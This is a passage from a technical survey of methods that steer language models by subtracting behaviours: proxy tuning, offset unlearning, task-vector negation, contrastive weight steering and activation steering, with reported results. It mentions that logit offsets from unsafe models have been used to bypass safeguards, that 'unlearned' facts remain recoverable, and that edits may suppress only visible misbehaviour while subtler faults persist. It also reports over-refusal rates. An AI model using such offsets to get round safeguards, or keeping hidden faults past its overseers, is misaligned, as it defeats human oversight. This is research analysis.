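Proxy tuning was less successful on code. The small expert was a 7B Llama model further trained on Python, and the score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts solves a programming problem. On one set of problems, proxy tuning raised the 13B model from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the small expert alone scored 68.9%. On another set, the steered 13B model scored 42.8% and the expert 53.6%. Even the steered 70B model beat the expert on only one of the two sets. The second grouping of the formula explains why, since the difference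 between a large and a small general-purpose model adds little to a model that has already specialised in code.

An expert trained for the task helped much more with maths than a general chat model did. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on school maths problems, the 70B model scored 53.9% with proxy tuning, compared with 40.6% for the expert alone and 67.9% for direct tuning. The training solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, a format that only the expert had been trained on, and more than 99% of the steered models' solutions used it. The offset can therefore make a very unlikely token the most likely one. A plausibility threshold based on the large model's probabilities could have blocked the format.

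### Which tokens change

Liu and colleagues measured how much proxy tuning changed the 13B model's probability for the token that the steered model ranked highest at each step. In maths solutions, that probability rose by 0.131 on average to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These changes affect the model's reasoning and stance more than its factual knowledge.

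The main experiments did not scale the offset. In a test on TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues multiplied it by an α between 0.2 and 2. Truthfulness kept rising with α, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then declined, probably because the model refused more questions. Refusals contain no false claims, so they may also account for some of the gain in truthfulness.

Mitchell and colleagues studied the same division between knowledge and manner by pairing a large untuned model with the offset from a small pair, and a small untuned model with the offset from a large pair. They tested three model families on 256 prompts from each of two datasets, with GPT-4 judging the answers. A larger untuned model mainly made answers more accurate, while an offset from larger models mainly made them more helpful. A large model with a small pair's offset closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between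 the small and large tuned models. GPT-4's reliability as a judge is a weak point, since it agreed with human annotators on whether an answer contained a factual error in only 61 of 100 cases. However, when the researchers rechecked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%.

They also combined two offsets. They fine-tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then used

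z + λ(s_help − s⁻) + (1 − λ)(s_safe − s⁻)

Varying λ from 0 to 1 produced a smooth trade-off between the two qualities without retraining. Replacing the 7B untuned model with a 70B one improved the whole range of trade-offs.

Logit subtraction usually needs a safeguard against errors on rare tokens, but this version seems to need little. Mitchell and colleagues tried applying the adjustment only to the tokens the small tuned model rated most likely. Factual errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with a loose cut-off but rose to about 0.35 with stricter ones, and helpfulness hardly changed. In contrastive decoding, removing the threshold produced gibberish. The methods probably differ because the two small models here share an origin. If the untuned model greatly overestimates the chance of "banana", the tuned one is likely to make the same mistake, so the ratio of their probabilities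 stays near 1.

The small tuned model also agrees with the full formula on most tokens, so it can produce the drafts for speculative sampling. On a 70B model, this raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15.

### Suppressing knowledge

An offset can also make a large model withhold what it has learned. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start with two identical copies of a small model, so the offset is initially zero. They train one copy and leave the other unchanged. Training evaluates the combined output of the large model and both small ones, so the trained copy learns an offset that stops the large model from giving the unwanted answers.

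Huang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They first trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on all 200, then tried to make it forget ten, using a pair of 7B models. The table shows the percentage of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's reply, as measured by ROUGE. Both unlearning methods in the table train the model to make answers about the ten authors less likely, and the researchers adjusted the training until each method matched a model that had never been trained on those ten.

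| Questions about | Before | Never trained on the ten | Direct unlearning | Offset unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten authors to forget | 95.6 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| The other 190 invented authors | 96.3 | 95.8 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Real authors | 85.2 | 89.5 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| General facts | 87.7 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

Offset unlearning preserved knowledge of real authors much better than direct unlearning did, but it suppressed knowledge of the other 190 invented authors almost as thoroughly as knowledge of the ten it targeted. A gentler method, which trains the model to give replies like "I don't have that information", preserved more knowledge of the 190 authors, with scores of 72.4 using the offset and 85.0 using direct training.

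The strength α has a narrow useful range. In one example, the model was meant to forget that the invented author Hina Ameen writes in the geology genre. When asked for her genre, it still gave the original answer word for word at α = 0.2 and paraphrased it at 0.5. At 1, the strength used in training, it gave a fluent but wrong answer, mythology. Higher strengths produced gibberish.

This example also shows that "unlearning" overstates what the method does. Huang and colleagues present it partly as a response to laws on the right to be forgotten, and they stress that it doesn't require keeping a list of sensitive facts. But the large model's parameters never change, so it still contains those facts, and anyone who can run it without the offset can recover them.

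*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) returns to a true anti-expert. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, the researchers train an assistant model to remember the material to be forgotten and forget everything else, then subtract its logits from the large model's. On other subjects the assistant's logits should be nearly equal, so subtracting them changes very little. The paper argues that Huang and colleagues' method keeps the usual training objective and therefore its usual faults, degenerate text and the loss of other knowledge. The results for the 190 authors support the claim that other knowledge is lost.

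*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) addresses a problem in financial forecasting. A language model asked to predict past share prices may remember them, which makes it look better at forecasting than it is. Merchant and Levy fine-tune one small model on information to be forgotten and another on information to be kept, then add the difference between their logits to the large model's. With two 4B models, this substantially reduced how often Gemma 3 27B recalled company takeovers it had memorised, and its score on a test of general knowledge barely fell. The two small models add about 30% to the computation per token.

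They also replaced the small models with trigram models, which take almost no compute to run, and got good results on a standard unlearning test based on news articles. Subtracting a trigram model made the text worse in contrastive decoding, but this method adds one trigram model and subtracts another, so most of their shared errors should cancel.

Errors that the two small models don't share remain in the offset. For example, when the large model writes "1." before a company's name, one small model might predict a name next while the other predicts a ticker symbol. The offset then reflects the difference in format instead of the difference in knowledge. Merchant and Levy found their 4B models prone to this, so they trained those models on questions and answers that the large model had written.

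An offset can remove safeguards just as easily. Huang and colleagues cite research that used the logits of unsafe models to bypass the safeguards of safer ones.

### Models with different vocabularies

As with DExperts, the models must share a vocabulary, so in practice they usually come from one family. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement by matching each token in one vocabulary to the token with the closest spelling in the other. They need to do this only once.

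The aim was to get long reasoning from a model that answers briefly. The offset came from a 1.5B model before and after training on long reasoning, and it raised the probability of words such as "Wait", which a model uses when it starts to check its own work. Adding the offset to Qwen2.5-32B, which has the same vocabulary as the small model, raised accuracy on hard competition problems from 44.7% to 55.3%, compared with about 72% for fully trained versions of the large model. Across six tests, the offset closed 30% to 45% of the gap to full training, depending on the version. On one maths contest, however, the steered 32B model scored 19.2%, barely more than the 18.8% that the small reasoning model scored alone. With matched vocabularies, the same offset also improved large models from three other families, and accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by as much as 26 percentage points.

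Matching by spelling is crude because one model may split a word where another does not. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead convert each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text (one byte per letter in English). Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". The program lists the token sequences that could cover those letters, including ones that run past them, such as "hypothesis" and "hypotenuse". It drops sequences that the model's own tokeniser would never produce, groups the rest by the byte that follows "hypot", and adds up the probabilities in each group. All the models then share a vocabulary of bytes, so the proxy-tuning formula applies unchanged.

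Hayase and colleagues used this to steer Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo2-1B, a model from a different developer.

| Test (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | OLMo2-1B, tuned | Llama, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge, with reasoning | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The steered model beat both of the others by more than 20 points on each test, so the larger model's knowledge and the smaller one's training complemented each other. But on open-ended instructions, its reported win rate was the same as the small expert's, 33.5%. Writing byte by byte is also slow, because English text has about 4.5 characters per token and the models therefore take several times as many steps.

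### Training the small model for its role

Ordinary proxy tuning trains the small model on its own and combines it with the large one only afterwards. A later method, consistent proxy tuning, trains the small model by optimizing the combined output, s⁺ + α(z − s⁻), so that it learns to correct the large model's mistakes. But this requires the large model's logits for every training example, and a company that charges for access will charge for each example.

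Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, reduce the number of requests by estimating most of those logits. They pick a small, varied set of training examples, obtain the large model's logits for them and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. They then train the small model against these predictions, querying the large model only where the uncertainty is high. In total, this method needed about 1.5% as many requests as consistent proxy tuning. The table gives average accuracy on eleven classification and question-answering tests.

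| Large model | Untuned | Proxy tuning | Consistent proxy tuning | Xie and colleagues | Small model, fully tuned, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 55.9 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.9 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79.3 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 90.8 |

Ordinary proxy tuning did worse in all four cases than a fully tuned small model alone, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B. Success on these tests depends on learning a narrow task, so a larger model's extra knowledge may help little, as with code. The small models were also at least half as large as most of the models they steered, and one was the same size. Even so, the result weakens the case for ordinary proxy tuning on capable recent models, at least for narrow tasks. Training the small model on the combined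 output made the combination better than the small model alone in three of the four cases.

### Access to logits

Proxy tuning is appealing largely because it doesn't need a model's parameters, but it does need the logits, and companies that keep their parameters secret rarely reveal all the logits. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the API (the interface customers' programs use to access the model) returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they could steer only a single token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

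Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The small expert scored only 37.2% by itself, which shows that a weaker model can usefully correct a stronger one. But Liu and colleagues trained this expert on articles they found by searching for the test questions, so general training on recent news would probably help less.

Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that providers were restricting access to logits further. Xie and colleagues met the same five-token limit in 2025 with Qwen-Plus, a model available only through Alibaba's API. They chose a task with yes-or-no answers so that both answers would almost always be among the five tokens. Adding a tuned Qwen3-14B raised accuracy from 90.9% to 93.5%, and training required only 31 requests to Qwen-Plus. On the 275 test questions, the combination answered seven more correctly than Qwen-Plus alone and three more than the tuned Qwen3-14B alone.

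Several APIs have a setting called logit bias, which lets customers add a chosen number to a token's logit. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Fireworks among the services that offer it. The setting stays the same throughout a reply, whereas a proxy-tuning offset changes with every token. To imitate proxy tuning, a customer would have to send a new request for each token, through an API that can continue unfinished text.

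Cohen and colleagues tested how much a fixed offset can achieve. They sampled answers from open models, scored them and calculated one number per token in the vocabulary, which they added to the logits at every step. On competition maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.3% to 33.1%. When they rewarded short answers instead, the offset made words that introduce explanations less likely and words that end an answer more likely. Llama's average answer shrank from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466. A fixed offset can make explanation less likely in general, but it can't selectively remove the unnecessary steps from a particular solution.

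## Subtracting a behaviour from a model's parameters, from 2022

A logit offset leaves the large model unchanged but requires running two more models alongside it for every token. An operator who has the large model's parameters can instead subtract the behaviour from them once, then run the edited model as usual. Ilharco and colleagues proposed this method, called task arithmetic, in December 2022.

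### Task vectors

The method starts with an ordinary fine-tune. The operator trains a copy of the model on examples of some kind of text, then subtracts the original parameters from the copy's. The result, a task vector, has one number for each parameter and records how far training moved it. If θ stands for the original parameters and θ⁻ for the parameters after training on toxic comments, the task vector is

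τ = θ⁻ − θ

Adding τ to the original gives back the toxic model. Subtracting λ times τ gives

θ_new = θ − λτ = (1 + λ)θ − λθ⁻

The right-hand side has the same form as the DExperts formula for an anti-expert alone, with parameters in place of logits. For very small parameter changes, the two methods would have almost the same effect, because the logits then change roughly in proportion to the change in parameters. If adding τ turns the logits z into z⁻, subtracting λτ turns them into about z − λ(z⁻ − z), which equals (1 + λ)z − λz⁻.

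Real fine-tuning makes larger changes than that, and reversing a change that made a model abusive may produce broken text instead of polite text. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) studied models that handle both images and text. They concluded that task arithmetic works when different directions in parameter space govern the model's behaviour on different kinds of input, a property that arises during the original training. If two behaviours depend on the same direction, subtracting one will damage the other.

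Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on GPT-2 Large, using comments that human annotators had rated highly toxic. They compared it with fine-tuning on non-toxic comments and with gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the gradient so that each training step makes the toxic comments less likely.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Average toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
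| Unaltered | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | 0.45 | over 10 billion |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Negation cut toxic outputs to a sixth and did better than training on clean text on all three measures. The random vector had no effect, so the reduction depends on the direction of the change. The toxicity figures look low beside those for DExperts because they count all outputs, not the worst of 25. The perplexity figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones either, because they measure how well the edited model predicts articles that people wrote, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the fluency of the steered model's own output. A model could still predict Wikipedia text well but write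 oddly when a prompt leads towards abuse.

Gradient ascent produced no toxic text because it destroyed the model. Training normally lowers the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, which can't fall below zero. Gradient ascent raises the loss instead, and because the loss has no upper limit, it can always be raised further. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Under gradient ascent, the gradient never shrinks below a fixed size and the process never settles, while task-vector negation converges. Negation trains the model only in the normal direction, then applies the reversal in a single step whose size the operator chooses.

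### What else a task vector contains

Negation has worked less well on a newer model, Llama-2-7B. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) applied it to this model and measured toxicity on two sets of prompts and accuracy on four control tests of maths, reasoning, general knowledge and questions in several languages.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control tests |
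|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

Subtracting the whole vector worked fairly well on RealToxicityPrompts but hardly at all on ToxiGen's hateful statements about groups. It also lowered scores on the control tests by over four points. Subtracting logits with contrastive decoding reduced toxicity about as much with almost no loss of accuracy, although those figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers.

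Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtracting the toxic vector weakens ordinary English as well as abuse because the vector, like an anti-expert used on its own, contains both. They collected seven other fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, trained on material such as physics books, Roman history and instructions, and computed a task vector for each. At every layer, they looked for directions that the toxic vector shares with the others. For two vectors, a direction counts as shared if the squared cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.85 (an angle of less than about 23 degrees). They removed the shared part from the toxic vector and subtracted only the rest from the model.

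This reduced ToxiGen toxicity by 47 points and preserved most of the accuracy on the control tests (the last row has two figures for these tests because the researchers made toxic vectors from two datasets). Using more of the other models to identify the shared part preserved more of the accuracy. The physics and history models play the same role as the expert in DExperts.

### Contrastive weight steering

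A more direct way to cancel the irrelevant part is to train a second model on the opposite behaviour. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, call this contrastive weight steering. ("Weight" in their name for it means a parameter.) To suppress sycophancy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model a set of simple questions under a system prompt that tells it to be sycophantic, and again under one that tells it to be the opposite.
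2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers.
3. Subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's. The original parameters drop out, leaving the difference between the two task vectors.
4. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the original model, or from another model fine-tuned from it.

This is the full DExperts formula applied to the parameters, so whatever both copies learn from the answers, such as their length and format, should cancel out. The fine-tunes are small and use LoRA, which trains a compact add-on to each matrix and leaves the matrix unchanged.

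Fierro and Roger tested how far such an edit generalises beyond its training questions. This matters because an operator may recognise sycophancy in short, simple exchanges but need to suppress it in quite different ones. They compared their method with persona vectors, which steer a model's activations using vectors computed from the same kind of prompted answers. On sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than earlier tests had, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Parameter editing worked better, especially at changing the content of the model's answers and not just their tone.

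Fierro and Roger also tested a case in which fine-tuning itself teaches sycophancy. They trained a model to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which the user suggested an answer that was always right. In the evaluation the suggestion was always wrong, and subtracting the sycophancy vector again reduced the model's deference more than activation steering did. They say the edit can remove part of the sycophancy that fine-tuning introduces while keeping the improvement at the task.

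A third comparison involved refusals. Training a model on school maths problems, which it never has reason to refuse, can make it too willing to answer harmful questions phrased as maths problems. Fierro and Roger made a parameter edit and an activation edit using only blatantly harmful questions. The parameter edit restored refusals on the disguised questions, but the activation edit did not. Mixing the blatantly harmful questions into the maths training also generalised well, so an operator who is training the model anyway may not need the parameter edit.

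When the researchers pushed models towards unethical choices, to test whether the edits work in that direction, activation steering more often produced reasoning that didn't match the final answer.

These differences may arise partly because steering adds the same vector whatever the model is reading. In Xu and colleagues' formula, a parameter edit multiplies the incoming activation, so the adjustment can be large where a user has just stated an opinion and close to zero elsewhere. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves a related result for steering that rescales a layer's output. Fine-tuning can change only what the layer adds to the running total, while steering changes the old total and the addition together, so each can express functions that the other can't. Training both at once outperformed either alone.

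The evidence on side effects is thin. Fierro and Roger report that their method changes behaviour more than activation steering does before general abilities decline, but they measured those abilities only with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also compared it mainly with a single activation method, and did not try hard to optimise their own method.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, independently tested the method, but used it to add refusals rather than suppress a behaviour. They edited only the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks, in six Llama and Gemma models. On questions about crime, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 42.2% of harmful requests and 1.2% of harmless ones. Activation steering raised these figures to 84.6% and 25.0%, and the parameter edit raised them to 86.0% and 15.4%. Across the six models, those with edited parameters refused 3.0% to 18.4% of harmless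 requests about crime, compared with 22.2% to 68.0% under activation steering.

That is a clear advantage over steering that is always on, but 15.4% would still annoy many users. Kasliwal and colleagues cut it to 2.6%, with 83.6% of harmful requests refused, by editing only the small part of those matrices that most affects whether the model refuses. Activation steering that switches on only for suspicious prompts cut it further on this model, to 1.8%, with 81.8% of harmful requests refused, but was erratic on others. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment once.

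### Misbehaviour that nobody can describe

Fierro and Roger caution that their method may suppress only misbehaviour that people can detect. Its training data come from a prompt in which someone has to describe the fault. A model might lose the crude version of a fault but keep a subtler one, and would then look better than it is.

Fierro and Roger offer some evidence that the vectors capture more than the examples used to compute them. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data sometimes makes a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger computed a vector for "evil" answers and measured the angle between it and the changes that various fine-tunes had made to the model's parameters. With a few exceptions, the changes from fine-tunes that cause emergent misalignment were closer in direction to the "evil" vector than the changes from other fine-tunes.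 The test didn't require any examples of the model misbehaving.

Detecting such a component is easier than removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports attempts to remove one from the parameters of three models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. If the general bad disposition were separable, removing it should reduce general misbehaviour more than the narrow behaviour in the training data. That didn't happen in any of the three models, and in one the narrow behaviour fell more. The removal used a direction in the model's activations rather than a pair of opposed fine-tunes, so the result doesn't directly refute Fierro and Roger. But it is a reason not to assume that a vector named after a trait contains little besides that trait.

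### The audit of robot-control models

The most thorough test of whether subtracting one behaviour damages others comes from robotics. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Their main model has about 1.4 billion parameters and can perform ten household tasks in a simulator, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove. For each task, they trained a specialist model, computed its task vector and subtracted that vector from the ten-task model. After each subtraction, they retested the model on all ten tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

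Subtracting the vector for opening the middle drawer reduced success at that task to 0%, while the model still put the bowl on the stove in 100% of attempts. With the same vector added, the model opened the drawer in 50% of attempts and put the bowl on the stove in 90%. A random change of the same size reduced success at opening the drawer only to 75%. So the effect depends on the vector's sign, and general damage from a large change doesn't fully explain the suppression.

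The same subtraction harmed some other tasks more than the stove task used as a control. It cut success at putting a wine bottle on the cabinet from 100% to 15%, and at putting a bowl in the top drawer from 95% to 0%.

With λ = 1 throughout, the ten tasks divided as follows:

| Outcome of subtracting a task's vector | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The task failed and the others partly survived | 5 |
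| The task mostly or partly survived | 3 |
| The task failed and so did all the others | 2 |

Wang and colleagues chose the best strength for each of the five in the top row and repeated the test from new starting positions. The success rate on all five targets stayed at 0%. The other tasks kept 52% of their original success rate on average, ranging from 78% for the drawer edit to 4% for the worst one. Four of the five edits reduced success on at least one unrelated task to 0%. Every task failed at λ = 1.5, which left little room for adjustment.

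The average angle between vectors, a measure of their similarity, didn't explain how much subtracting one vector damaged the other tasks. It was close to 90 degrees in all four groups of tasks that the researchers tried, including groups in which subtracting one vector destroyed nearly everything. An operator therefore can't tell from the angle whether an edit is safe, and has to test the other behaviours one by one.

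Subtracting several vectors was even worse. With two, the robot succeeded at the remaining tasks 10% of the time, and with three or more it could do nothing, even though Wang and colleagues had reduced the strength to compensate. Removing the overlap between the vectors first didn't help. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* describes damage building up in a similar way when an operator removes one body of knowledge after another from a language model.

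For the drawer task, Wang and colleagues also compared negation with methods that need data and further training. Every method eliminated the drawer task, but they differed in their effect on the other nine tasks, whose average success rate was 93.3% before any edit and 73.9% after negation. Gradient ascent, which had also ruined GPT-2, reduced all nine to zero. Two versions that also train on the tasks to be kept reached 66.1% and 88.3%, and retraining from the start without the drawer task reached 95.6%. Negation is therefore a reasonable option for someone who has the task vector but no other data, though better methods are available to someone who has data.

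A robot may be an unusually severe test, because each movement changes what the camera sees next and a small early error can ruin the whole attempt. A chatbot with slightly worse predictions usually still gives an answer. But language models also continue from their own output, so errors can accumulate over a long reply, and neither Wikipedia perplexity nor a multiple-choice test would detect this.

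### A lasting edit

After the subtraction, the model takes no more compute to run than the original and doesn't need a second model running alongside it. It works with any software that ran the original, and the operator can share it with the change built in.

The drawback of editing the parameters is that the operator can't adjust the strength for each request. With a logit offset, a service could subtract toxicity for most users but turn the subtraction off for a novelist writing an abusive character. With an edited model, both would get the same strength, λ. Computing a version with a different λ is quick (under a second for the robot model), but the service would have to store and run each version separately. A plausibility threshold also can't block a bad adjustment at a particular token, because by then the change has affected every layer.

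A suppressed behaviour can return even if the edit stays in the parameters. Wang and colleagues retrained the robot model that had lost the drawer task, and after 250 steps it succeeded in 85% of attempts, while a model that had never learned the task was still at 0%. The subtraction had evidently masked the skill without erasing it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a related result for language models with up to 14 billion parameters, after researchers had written a steering adjustment into the parameters. Routine fine-tuning left the adjustment in place, but the old behaviour came back in some runs. Someone who fine-tunes an edited model can therefore undo the suppression without meaning to, and checking that the edit is still in the parameters won't reveal this.

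## Subtracting a direction from a model's activations, from 2023

An operator can suppress a behaviour without changing the model's parameters by subtracting a steering vector, which represents the behaviour, from the activations as the model runs. The operator can vary the strength of suppression between requests, and the method takes only one vector subtraction per token at a single layer. Since 2023, researchers have usually computed the steering vector by contrasting the model's activations on two kinds of text.

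### Activation Addition: one pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, found that two very short prompts can be enough. With the prompts "Love" and "Hate", their method, Activation Addition, works like this:

1. The program pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. It runs the model on each prompt and records the activations at a chosen layer.
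3. It subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get the steering vector.
4. It runs the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, adds a multiple of the steering vector to the activations of the first few tokens, and lets the remaining layers continue.

The unaltered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

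In *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of the paper, Turner and colleagues report that adding the "Love" activations without subtracting anything worked less well. The second prompt probably cancels what the two prompts have in common, as the expert does in DExperts.

The second prompt also determines what a negative weight does. Reversing "Love" minus "Hate" gives "Hate" minus "Love", so subtracting this vector pushes the text towards hatred rather than indifference. Turner and colleagues made another vector by subtracting a blank space from "weddings". Adding it at the best layer of GPT-2 XL put wedding-related words in more than 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% normally. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings, but those that fell most had no obvious theme and changed less. Subtracting the vector would presumably make this second group more likely,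 since a blank space isn't the opposite of a wedding.

### Contrastive Activation Addition: the average of many pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts also reflects incidental features of those prompts. To reduce this noise, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. For sycophancy, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions. In one, a user says he is a devoted Sikh and asks which of two statements the model agrees with more. One statement praises Sikh teachings as essential, and the other says they are not the only route to a moral life.

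The researchers made two copies of each question, added the letter of the sycophantic answer to one and the other letter to the second, and recorded the activation at the letter. The steering vector is

v = average of (h with the sycophantic answer − h with the other answer)

At that point the model has not written anything sycophantic. But when Panickssery and colleagues let it continue, it usually justified whichever answer they had chosen for it, so the activation at the letter probably reflects what the model would write next.

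The two copies in this design also differ in the answer letter. If the sycophantic answer were always A, the vector would partly represent "A instead of B". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) avoids this by using 450 questions in which exactly half of the sycophantic answers are labelled A, so the effect of the letter cancels in the average. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) instead ends both texts in a pair with the same token.

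To steer, the program adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt:

h_new = h + αv

When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it "a great idea" at α = 2. At α = −2, it replied that it couldn't recommend such a diet. GPT-4 also rated the sycophancy of the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The average fell from 0.58 to 0.26 at α = −1 and rose to 1.26 at α = 1. The average was already near the bottom of the scale, so a negative weight could lower it only slightly.

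### Subtraction and directional ablation

The same vector can measure how much of a behaviour is present in an activation. Let v̂ be v rescaled to a length of one. The product v̂·h, called the component of h along v̂, measures how far h points in that direction. Panickssery and colleagues used a vector for short-sightedness to examine an answer to the question of whether the model would prefer a small cake now or a larger one later. The words "just a small one now" had a positive component, and the words expressing a choice to wait had a negative one.

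Directional ablation uses this measurement to decide how much to subtract:

h_new = h − (v̂·h)v̂

The component along v̂ becomes zero, and everything at right angles to v̂ stays the same. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) credits the method to Arditi and colleagues (2024) and applies it at every token and every layer, which prevents later layers from adding the direction back.

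Suppose v̂ represents sycophancy, and compare ablation with subtracting a fixed 3 units (the numbers are invented):

| Activation while the model is | Component before | After subtracting 3 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| flattering the user | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| answering neutrally | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| disagreeing with the user | −2 | −5 | 0 |

Fixed subtraction leaves some flattery in the first case and pushes the other two past zero, towards the opposite of sycophancy. A model steered this way might contradict a user who is right. Ablation can't overshoot, but it removes the disagreement in the last row, which an operator trying to suppress sycophancy would presumably want to keep.

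*THESIS-MoE* (2026) compares the two approaches for sycophancy in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. It gives the second approach a strength, c:

h_new = h − c(v̂·h)v̂

This multiplies the component by 1 − c. Setting c to 0.5 halves the component, setting it to 1 removes it (directional ablation), and only values above 1 reverse its sign. The size of the change is proportional to the component, so activations with little sycophantic signal barely change.

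*Flattery in Motion* (2025) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about videos, using ten directions instead of one and a strength between 0 and 1. Too high a strength damaged the models' reasoning, even though the subtraction never pushed a component past zero. The choice of directions may be one reason. The method subtracts the average difference between sycophantic and ordinary activations before finding the directions, so they describe how the pairs vary around that average and may partly miss the average itself.

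Zero is also not always the right target. If ordinary answers have an average component of 4 and sycophantic ones 7, ablation sets both to zero, a value that neither kind normally has. Subtracting 3, the difference between the averages, moves the typical sycophantic answer to 4. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that ablated activations are not guaranteed to be meaningful, and that ablation makes some models produce nonsense.

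### From a vector to token probabilities

Subtracting v still requires choosing a strength, and the vector alone doesn't show what a given strength will do to the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of strength for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has no layers. Each context has its own vector h, and multiplying h by a matrix W gives the logits. The paper assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in its training data. It also treats each concept as a separate set of tokens, which are more likely in contexts that express the concept than in others.

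The steering vector v is the average h over contexts with the concept minus the average h over contexts without it. Adding αv gives the logits

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

Because multiplying by W preserves sums and averages, Wv is the average logit vector in contexts with the concept minus the average in contexts without it. Since logits are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, the entry in Wv for any token t equals, apart from another such constant,

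M(t) = average log P(t) with the concept − average log P(t) without it

Softmax ignores the constant, which leaves

new P(t) ∝ P(t) × exp(αM(t))

This has the form of DExperts, with M(t) replacing the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits. M(t) is the same in every context, whereas DExperts recalculates the difference for each one. Steering in this model therefore adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's logit, like the fixed offset that Cohen and colleagues added through logit bias.

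### Why too much subtraction doesn't give neutral text

Suppose a model is replying to the user with the dessert diet and has written "That idea is". It has four possible next words, and v is a sycophancy vector (the numbers are again invented):

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = −1 | α = −2 | α = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 2 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| unusual | 0 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
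| unhealthy | −1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
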